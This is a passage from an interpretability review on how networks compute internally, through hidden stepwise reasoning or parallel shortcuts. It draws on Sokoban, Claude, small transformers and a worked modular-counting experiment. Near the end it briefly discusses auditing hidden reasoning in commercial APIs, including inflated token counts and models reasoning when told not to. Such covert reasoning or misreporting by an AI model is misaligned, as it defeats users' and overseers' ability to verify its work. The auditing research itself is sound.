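Random vectors succeeded almost a third of the time in most columns, though the rate varied widely between vectors. The 56.2 per cent for boxes in the first layer is therefore much weaker evidence than it would seem without the control.

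In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went on to work out how a network of the same design builds its plans. The network has 96 channels, each holding one activation for every square, and they found that 59 of these channels store future paths. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means a box or the player will move right from that square. Clearing the stored values in the path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels than others, they also cleared 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent.

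The weights between channels extend a path square by square, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. If a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and removes its last few squares, so another route can take over. When two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Changing the channels for the player's path made the network switch to a chosen action 53.2 per cent of the time, while changing the directions found by earlier probes worked 20.7 per cent of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that only correlate with the plan, which is the problem described above with ten copies of a number. For boxes, the rates were closer, at 86.3 per cent for the channels and 82.5 per cent for the probe directions.

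Taufeeque and colleagues' account, in which paths grow through the extension weights, also predicts that stronger weights should sustain longer paths. When the researchers multiplied these weights by 1.4, the network solved a 40 × 40 level, though it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards.

Of all the cases here, Sokoban gives the best evidence for hidden steps, because each extension of a path starts from the one before. But the network also works in parallel within those steps. It extends several paths at once, and if every round added one square at each end, a path of 20 squares would need only ten rounds. The network's design also favours this method, since its activations have the layout of the board and it reuses its weights. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a feed-forward network as well, so repeating the same layers isn't essential.

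### Middle facts and rhymes in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, gets from a particular prompt to a particular answer. They mapped which features, or patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable idea, contribute to which others.

In the Dallas question, which Lindsey and colleagues use as an example, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento, as we would expect if it used a hidden intermediate step. A review by ht0324 singles out this experiment as convincing. The failures that Balesni and colleagues found with invented facts therefore don't mean that language models never combine two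 facts internally.

A swap can succeed even if the model also links Dallas directly to Austin. Suppose the Texas features add 4 to Austin's logit and a direct link adds 1. After the swap, the 4 goes to Sacramento while Austin still gets 1 from the direct link, so the model gives Sacramento about 20 times the probability of Austin. An experimenter can test for a direct link by removing the Texas features without replacing them. If the model still ranks Austin above other capitals, something other than those features contributes to the answer.

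*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* also describes planning in rhyming verse. Features for possible rhymes, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before Claude began the new line, and they shaped the line that followed. The intermediate result is the line's last word, which the model represents several forward passes before writing it. This is evidence for hidden steps in which the result of an early pass guides later ones, though only over a single line.

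Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths for addition. One estimates the size of the sum, and another works out its last digit. If the estimate for 47 + 36 is in the eighties and the last digit is 3, the sum must be 83. Neither path needs the other's result, so this is a parallel shortcut, like the addition module that Goodfire described.

According to Sandmann and colleagues, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of one general algorithm. One rule might make answers between 80 and 90 more likely, and another might do the same for answers ending in 3, with each rule active only for certain inputs. This is closer to a parallel shortcut than to looking up whole problems, because each rule covers many sums. But some problems may not be covered by any rule, and the rules may not extend to larger numbers. Disabling one rule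 would test this explanation, because it should cause errors mainly on the problems that rule covers, whereas damage to a general algorithm should cause errors on all kinds of problem.

### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

Anthropic's researchers have since used a tool called the Jacobian lens to look for intermediate results across many tasks at once (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens identifies concepts that the model is ready to put into words by measuring an activation's average causal effect, over many contexts, on what the model eventually writes.

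Gurnee and colleagues report causal evidence that models use these concepts in reasoning. Once the representation of France is active, for example, the model can use it to find the capital, the currency or the continent. When they blocked such representations, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost abilities that depend on more deliberate reasoning.

Hidden steps require an intermediate result that several later operations can use, which a stored answer doesn't provide. But evidence of such use doesn't establish the order of the steps in any particular problem. The lens also detects concepts that the model could express in words, so it may miss quantities in a parallel shortcut that have no natural name, such as a position on a helix.

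### One step per layer in small transformers

Researchers can explain small models more completely because they can compare the weights with a design worked out on paper. In *The Buffer Mechanism for Multi-Step Information Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a three-layer transformer on shuffled pairs such as A→B and B→C. Given a starting symbol, the model had to name the symbol two links away.

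The first layer joins the two symbols of every pair. In each later layer, the last position copies the second symbol of the pair that begins with its current symbol. Following A→B→C therefore takes one layer to retrieve B and another to retrieve C.

The last position now holds A, B and C together, so the network needs a way to keep them apart. Wang and colleagues propose that it stores each result in its own buffer, meaning that it multiplies the result by a different matrix W_i before adding it to the rest. If x and y are two positions' activations, with contents a_i and b_j in their buffers, attention can compare a chosen pair:

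$$x\,W_i^{\top} W_j\, y^{\top} = a_i b_j^{\top} + O\!\left(\frac{n}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here n is the number of buffers, d is the width of the network, and the matrices are random. The product a_i b_j is close to 1 if both buffers hold the same symbol and close to 0 if they hold different symbols. With three buffers and a width of 400, interference from the other contents is on the order of 0.15, which is small enough to distinguish the two cases.

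The trained weights had the structure this comparison needs, and that structure emerged as accuracy rose. The model solved every test problem that joined familiar symbols with new links, and more than 82 per cent of the problems that included a symbol it had never trained on, which rules out lookup of stored links. Wang and colleagues also set the weights of an eight-layer transformer by hand, using the same design, and it could follow seven links without training.

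This is strong evidence for hidden steps in networks with enough layers. When a chain had more links than the model had layers, the models instead combined links in parallel, as Tian and colleagues found with their three-layer models. The same kind of network can therefore use hidden steps on short chains and a parallel shortcut on longer ones.

When a model writes out each step, it can also reuse the same buffers, so two layers are enough for a chain of any length. Within a single pass, each new result needs its own buffer.

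### Little global planning before written reasoning

Hidden steps might also determine a model's answer before it starts writing its reasoning. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 12 kinds of task. They trained probes to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length of the reasoning from activations at every point in a chain of thought. They used Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks.

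In one task, the model had to say whether a given digit appears an odd or even number of times in a sequence. The whole sequence was in the prompt, so in principle the model could have worked out the answer before writing anything. In the smaller model, the probe gave the correct answer a probability between 0.49 and 0.51 when the model had three, two or one digits left to count. The probability rose to 0.97 immediately after the model counted the last digit. Without written steps, both models did little better than guessing, which also suggests they had no internal method for this task.

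On questions about common sense and general knowledge, by contrast, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens, but less accurately than the model did when asked to answer immediately. Xu and colleagues take these early signals to be a rough impression of the answer rather than the outcome of a plan. This is consistent with lookup or a quick association. The signals can also help decide when to skip written reasoning. When Qwen3-32B skipped it for confident early predictions, it did so on 16.2 per cent of common-sense questions and none of the digit-counting ones, and average accuracy over all the tasks fell by 0.03 points.

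The probes for length show why a control matters. They predicted the length of the reasoning well on digit counting, but this need not indicate planning, because longer sequences take longer to count and the length of the sequence can be read from the input. When the task was to follow a path through a network of points, the length of the reasoning depended on the path rather than the size of the input, and the early predictions were poor.

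A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful patch. The answer might be present in a form that these probes can't detect, and Xu and colleagues did not change any activations. Their results also don't conflict with the planned rhymes, since choosing the end of a line requires much less foresight than working out the result of a long calculation in advance.

### Chosen examples and partial explanations

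The evidence for hidden steps comes largely from examples where researchers expected to find them. Jenner and colleagues kept about 2.5 per cent of their original puzzles, and discarded the others mostly because the weaker network could solve them. In 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering, the opponent replied on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker when the squares differed. Keeping only puzzles that Leela solved also excluded the cases in which its late layers discard the right move.

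Selection is harder to assess in the work on Claude. Taufeeque and colleagues object that its explanations hold only for the prompts the researchers traced, whereas an explanation based on weights applies to every input. The Texas experiment shows that Claude can use the middle fact, but not how often it does so. To estimate that, someone would have to draw two-hop questions at random, choose the patch and the predicted answer before looking at the activations, and count failures as well as successes.

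Even careful tracing leaves parts of a network unexplained. In the Sokoban network, 21 channels had no clear interpretation, and clearing the channels outside the plan still did some damage. Jenner and colleagues found several components of look-ahead in Leela but could not describe the algorithm precisely. An unexplained part may contain a shortcut that produces the same answer, so a patch should change the answer to a specific new one, not merely make the old one less likely.

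When a patch works on only some inputs, the average success rate can hide what the network is doing. If the patch produces the predicted answer 60 per cent of the time, the network may use hidden steps on 60 per cent of inputs and lookup on the rest. Or it may use both on every input, with the hidden steps strong enough to decide the answer only 60 per cent of the time. The changes in log odds can help separate these possibilities. They should be either large or close to zero in the first case, and moderate on almost every input in the second.

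## A complete test worked through on modular counting

Suppose a developer supplies a 4-layer transformer that reads 25 numbers, each from 0 to 6, and gives their sum modulo 7 as its next token. It is nearly always right. The developer trained it on random sequences in which all seven numbers were equally likely, but doesn't say whether the model ever wrote out its steps. An experimenter who has the weights wants to know how the model gets its answers.

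### Methods that fit in four layers

The network is too shallow to keep a running total by adding one number per layer. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) explains that a running counter needs at least as many layers as handoffs, so it would need at least 24 here. Other ways of counting don't have this limit.

Strict pairwise addition doesn't fit either, since the layer-by-layer doubling that Li and colleagues looked for covers only 16 numbers in four layers. But attention can add more than two numbers at once, which leaves four candidates:

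- **Lookup.** The network stored the answer to each sequence.
- **Grand total.** It adds all 25 numbers and reduces the sum modulo 7 once.
- **Block totals.** It adds the numbers in separate blocks, for example five blocks of five, reduces each total, then adds the five remainders and reduces again.
- **Running totals in leaps.** Each layer adds the next six or seven numbers to the total so far, so the network holds the remainders after, say, the 7th, 13th, 19th and 25th numbers.

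A model that computes running totals in leaps is taking hidden steps, while one that computes grand totals or block totals is using a parallel shortcut. Liu and colleagues point out that leaps generally need a very wide network, because a layer may have to treat every possible stretch of inputs as a separate case. Addition avoids this because the layer needs only the sum of the stretch.

Four layers are enough for much longer sequences than these. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained a four-layer transformer to count modulo 8 on sequences of 100 inputs, and it reached 99.26 per cent accuracy.

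### Building the reference models

The results will be easier to interpret when compared with those of networks whose method the experimenter has constrained. Three such reference models can have the same architecture as the unknown network.

The memoriser trains on the same 2,000 sequences until it gets them all right. The experimenter gives each sequence a random remainder as its answer, so there is no rule to learn and the memoriser has to store the answers instead of calculating them.

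The writer produces all 25 running remainders as text. Tsilivis and colleagues used an embedding width of 512, an MLP width of 2,048 and 128 attention heads. The experimenter should also alter one written remainder and confirm that the later ones change with it.

Training for the third model starts with written steps and then removes them in stages, from the left. This works in only about a third of runs, so the chance that ten runs all fail is about 2 per cent. More attention heads should help, because Tsilivis and colleagues found that they consistently raised the success rate on the odd-or-even counter. Removing the steps guarantees that the model no longer writes them, but it could still be using a grand total, block totals or leaps to reach the answer.

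To be certain which method a network uses, the experimenter can build the network instead of training it. *Tracr* (2023) introduces a program that compiles human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, partly so that researchers can try their tools on models they fully understand. *ALTA* (2024) does something similar and includes a program that works out whether the number of ones is odd or even by handling one position per layer. Compiled versions of the grand-total, block-total and leap methods would show whether a test can detect each of them. If a test misses block totals in a network built to use them, it needs fixing before anyone applies it to the network whose method is unknown.

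A network trained directly on answers would also be useful, because it never had written steps to remove. Ordinary training often fails to produce one, but two changes help:

- *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) changes the mixture of training inputs and the loss. With 16 numbers modulo 257, the share of answers within 0.5 per cent of the modulus rose from 1.3 to 99.8 per cent.
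- *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus* (2026) keeps the inputs uniform and adds the remainder for a larger modulus as a training target. With 100,000 examples of eight numbers modulo 31, accuracy reached 89.1 per cent, while the baseline learned nothing.

The auxiliary modulus suits this experiment better than the mixture of inputs. Changing the mixture also changes which totals the network was trained on, and the skewed test depends on those totals.

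### Predictions for each method

Guessing would score 14.3 per cent. The entries below follow from how each method works and are not reported results.

| Method | Fresh sequences | Longer sequences | Skewed inputs | Patched internal totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% | No effect |
| Grand total | Near 100% | Falls | Falls sharply if the network learned only typical totals | Partial totals have no effect |
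| Block totals | Near 100% | Falls if the blocks have fixed positions | Near 100% | Answer follows the block's own total |
| Running totals in leaps | Near 100% | Falls when the layers run out | Near 100% | Answer follows the total of everything so far |
| Written running totals | Near 100% | Falls least | Near 100% | Answer follows the altered written total |

A few hundred fresh sequences are enough to distinguish lookup from the other methods because the gap in scores is so large. The other methods all score near 100 per cent, so this test can't distinguish between them.

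Longer sequences are the weakest test. A network trained only on sequences of 25 numbers may fail on a 26th number, whatever its method, because it has never used that position. Longer sequences also have larger totals, with 40 uniform numbers adding up to 120 on average. *ALTA* separates the two effects for the odd-or-even task by recording accuracy by both input length and the number of ones. In modular counting, the experimenter can add 15 zeros to a familiar sequence, which changes the length but not the total.

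Even with the zeros, a grand-total network may fail because attention computes averages. A total of 75 gives an average of 3 over 25 positions but 1.875 over 40, so a network that always multiplies the average by 25 would get about 47 for the longer input.

### Deriving the skewed-input prediction

A number drawn evenly from 0 to 6 has a mean of 3 and a variance of (7² − 1)/12 = 4. The total of 25 independent numbers therefore has

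$$\text{mean} = 25 \times 3 = 75, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{25 \times 4} = 10$$

Suppose the experimenter draws each number by counting the successes in six tries, each with a 5/6 chance of success. The numbers average 5 and the totals average 125, which is five standard deviations above the training mean. The new totals have a standard deviation of about 4.6, and their remainders are almost evenly spread, so guessing still scores 14.3 per cent.

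Totals this high rarely occur in training. A uniform sequence adds up to 125 or more about once in 12 million, so the 6.4 million sequences in Tsilivis and colleagues' recipe would probably include none. By a similar estimate, every total from 37 to 113 would occur more than a hundred times. About 99 per cent of the skewed sequences have totals above 113, so a grand-total network that has learned the remainder for each total separately should do badly on them.

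Block totals are much less affected. Five numbers total between 0 and 30, and even five sixes occur once in 16,807 uniform blocks, or about 380 times in 6.4 million. A skewed block has an average total of 25, and 1.5 per cent of uniform blocks reach at least that. Training therefore covers every reduction the network needs. Leaps of six or seven numbers are also short enough for training to cover nearly all the sums that the skewed sequences produce.

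This is a derivation, not a reported result. The closest published test, by Tsilivis and colleagues, used totals averaging 120 and didn't establish which internal method the networks used.

A network that computes a grand total could still pass by learning a rule that repeats each time the total rises by seven, such as a wave, instead of a separate remainder for each total. Liu and colleagues note that their construction becomes much smaller if the network has periodic units. Failing on skewed inputs is therefore stronger evidence that a network uses a grand total than passing is that it doesn't.

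A failure needs a control too, because skewed sequences are unusual in more than their totals. The experimenter can mix 12 numbers that average 5 with 12 that average 1 and add one 3. Many of the numbers are then extreme, but the total still averages 75. If the network also fails on these sequences, the unfamiliar total can't be the whole explanation.

The wrong answers provide more evidence. Zhang and Li shuffled inputs to find out whether their models used the order. When the task is addition, shuffling doesn't change the right answer, so only errors are informative. A network that uses only the grand total should give the same answer, right or wrong, to every sequence that adds up to 125. If a network uses block totals, its errors should depend on which numbers share a block.

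Wrong answers might also agree because the network outputs one wrong remainder more often than the others. To check this, the experimenter can compare pairs of sequences that both total 125 with pairs in which one totals 125 and the other 132. The correct remainder is 6 for both totals. If the wrong answers agree more often when the totals match, the answer probably depends on the total.

### Swapping partial totals

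Activation patching can distinguish a network that computes running totals from one that computes block totals. At certain positions, a running-total network holds the remainder of the total so far, while a block-total network holds the remainder of a single block's total. A grand-total network may hold neither, because it can read all 25 numbers at once from the position where it answers.

Suppose the five blocks of a sequence have remainders 3, 1, 6, 0 and 4, so the answer is 0. After ten numbers the running remainder is 4, and the block from the sixth to the tenth number has a remainder of 1. The experimenter copies the activations at the tenth number from a donor sequence into this one. The table shows the predicted answers for two donors.

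| Change in the donor | Running remainder after ten | Remainder of numbers 6–10 | Answer with running totals | Answer with block totals | Answer with a grand total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First five numbers have remainder 5 instead of 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Numbers 6–10 have remainder 4 instead of 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The donor that differs in the first five numbers distinguishes running totals from block totals. The other donor tests whether the activations at that position contain a partial total that affects the answer. Both donors should have the same tenth number as the original sequence, because otherwise the swap also brings in a different input.

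The tenth position is only an example. A network with leaps might hold its totals after the 7th and 13th numbers, so the experimenter has to try every layer and position, using donors suited to each position. A network with 4 layers and 25 inputs has 100 places to try, so the experimenter should pick the place on one set of sequences and measure the effect on another, as with a choice among many fillers. If a swap only disrupts the network and produces a random wrong answer, that answer will match the predicted one a sixth of the time.

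Zhang and Li made similar swaps in recurrent networks on a harder task. They exchanged a few components of the internal state, then gave both networks the same remaining inputs. The answers followed the donor's state, as expected if the networks use those components to keep track.

Probes can help locate a partial total, but they can also pick up position instead. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) describes this risk in a related counting task, where each counted item adds two tokens to the written trace, so the count rises with the trace's length. In modular counting, the unreduced total after i numbers averages 3i, so a probe could estimate it from position alone. The remainder is evenly distributed at every position, so it is the better quantity to probe for.

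Even a successful swap doesn't identify the complete method. Li and colleagues describe the patterns they looked for as necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm.

### Combining the tests

Bayes' rule combines the results by multiplying the prior probability of each method M by the probability that it would produce each result r:

$$P(M \mid r_1, r_2, r_3) \propto P(M)\,P(r_1 \mid M)\,P(r_2 \mid M)\,P(r_3 \mid M)$$

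Suppose the unknown network gets 99 per cent of fresh sequences right but only 35 per cent of skewed ones, and swapping partial totals never has the predicted effect. The network writes no steps, so four methods remain possible, and we give each a prior probability of 25 per cent. The likelihoods in the table are assumed for illustration.

| Method | Fresh: 99% | Skewed: 35% | Swaps: no effect | Product | Probability afterwards |
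|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 0.001 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.1% |
| Grand total | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 94.0% |
| Block totals | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 2.9% |
| Running totals in leaps | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 2.9% |

The 94 per cent is too high, because the tests are not independent. A poorly trained block-total network might reduce its totals inaccurately and also spread them over many positions. Poor training would then make it fail the skewed test and also show no effect of a swap. If failing the skewed test raises the chance of a failed swap from 0.2 to 0.6 for block totals and leaps, the probability of a grand total drops to 84 per cent. If the swaps add no information, it is 80 per cent.

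The experimenter can replace some of the assumed likelihoods with measurements by running each test on many reference models and counting the outcomes. The calculation covers only the listed methods. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that in small trained networks, many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. A high probability for the grand-total method therefore means only that it fits better than the three alternatives.

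Repeating a test helps only if the methods predict different results. Suppose that a swap gives the running-total answer 90 per cent of the time in a network with leaps and 5 per cent of the time in one with block totals. If the network does use leaps, each swap adds on average

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.05} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.95} \approx 2.4 \text{ nats}$$

of evidence for them. Odds of 20 to 1 take ln 20, or 3.0 nats, so about two swaps should be enough under these assumptions. If both methods get every fresh sequence right, a million more fresh sequences add nothing.

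He, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed a general theory of this limit in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain that respond identically to every input at a chosen delay. Trials that set the input and read the output at that delay cannot distinguish the two networks. The expected odds reach 20 to 1 after about 17 trials if one internal unit is recorded, or after about four trials if all four units are.

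The result also applies only to the network tested, so a second network from the same developer needs its own swaps. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether the number of ones was odd or even, and all reached 100 per cent accuracy. By their measure, the smallest set of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### When only the answers are visible

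An outside experimenter usually can't patch activations in a commercial language model. They also can't use the argument from four layers unless the company has published the model's depth.

The skewed test also loses most of its value, because it relied on knowing which totals appeared in the network's training, and nobody outside the company knows that. A large model has probably also learned from ordinary arithmetic to divide numbers like 125 by 7, so it could use a grand total and still pass.

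Fresh sequences remain a good test for lookup. Longer sequences can show how accuracy declines as the work grows, but not why. Comparing wrong answers also still works, because it requires only pairs of sequences with equal totals and pairs with unequal totals.

All these tests assume that the model answers immediately. *CoIn* (2025) notes that providers typically hide the reasoning and return only the answer, so users can't verify how much reasoning the model did. It proposes an audit by a trusted third party, which detected inflated token counts with a success rate of up to 94.7 per cent. Inflated counts are a billing problem, whereas the concern in this experiment is that the model reasoned when it was not supposed to. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) estimates the amount of hidden reasoning from the question and answer alone, but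 such an estimate can't show that there was none.

If the provider really has switched off reasoning, an outside experimenter can still reach three verdicts:

- High accuracy on fresh sequences means that the model isn't recalling whole sequences.
- Near-chance immediate answers, with near-perfect written ones, suggest that it has no reliable method without written steps.
- Wrong answers that agree when the totals match suggest that the answer depends on the grand total.

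Tests that look only at a model's answers can't establish that it uses hidden steps, because a model that computes block totals could give the same answers. Asking more questions won't necessarily help, since He and colleagues prove that every recurrent network in their setting has a feed-forward counterpart with the same responses at any chosen delay.

### Results that leave the question open

Even with full access to the weights, we may find that the network passes the fresh and skewed tests but that no swap affects it. It could then be using a grand total with a repeating rule, or storing partial totals in several places so that changing one has no effect. Swapping several positions at once would help distinguish these possibilities. If the swaps also have no effect on the compiled block-total network, the test is faulty.

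Middling accuracy on fresh sequences is also hard to interpret. In some tasks it reflects partial knowledge. On a task with 12 possible states, one of Zhang and Li's transformers identified the right group of four states 99.96 per cent of the time but the exact state only 24.98 per cent of the time, about what guessing within the group would give. A modulo-7 counter can't produce this pattern, because 7 is prime and its states don't divide into smaller groups that addition preserves. An accuracy of 60 per cent could come from a general method that often makes errors or from one that works only on certain inputs. Sorting the errors by total and by the position of large numbers may show which.

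If a commercial model gets every answer right, the experimenter has no errors to compare and must lengthen the sequences until mistakes appear. If they appear only at several hundred numbers, they may come from the model losing track of the input rather than from the way it adds.
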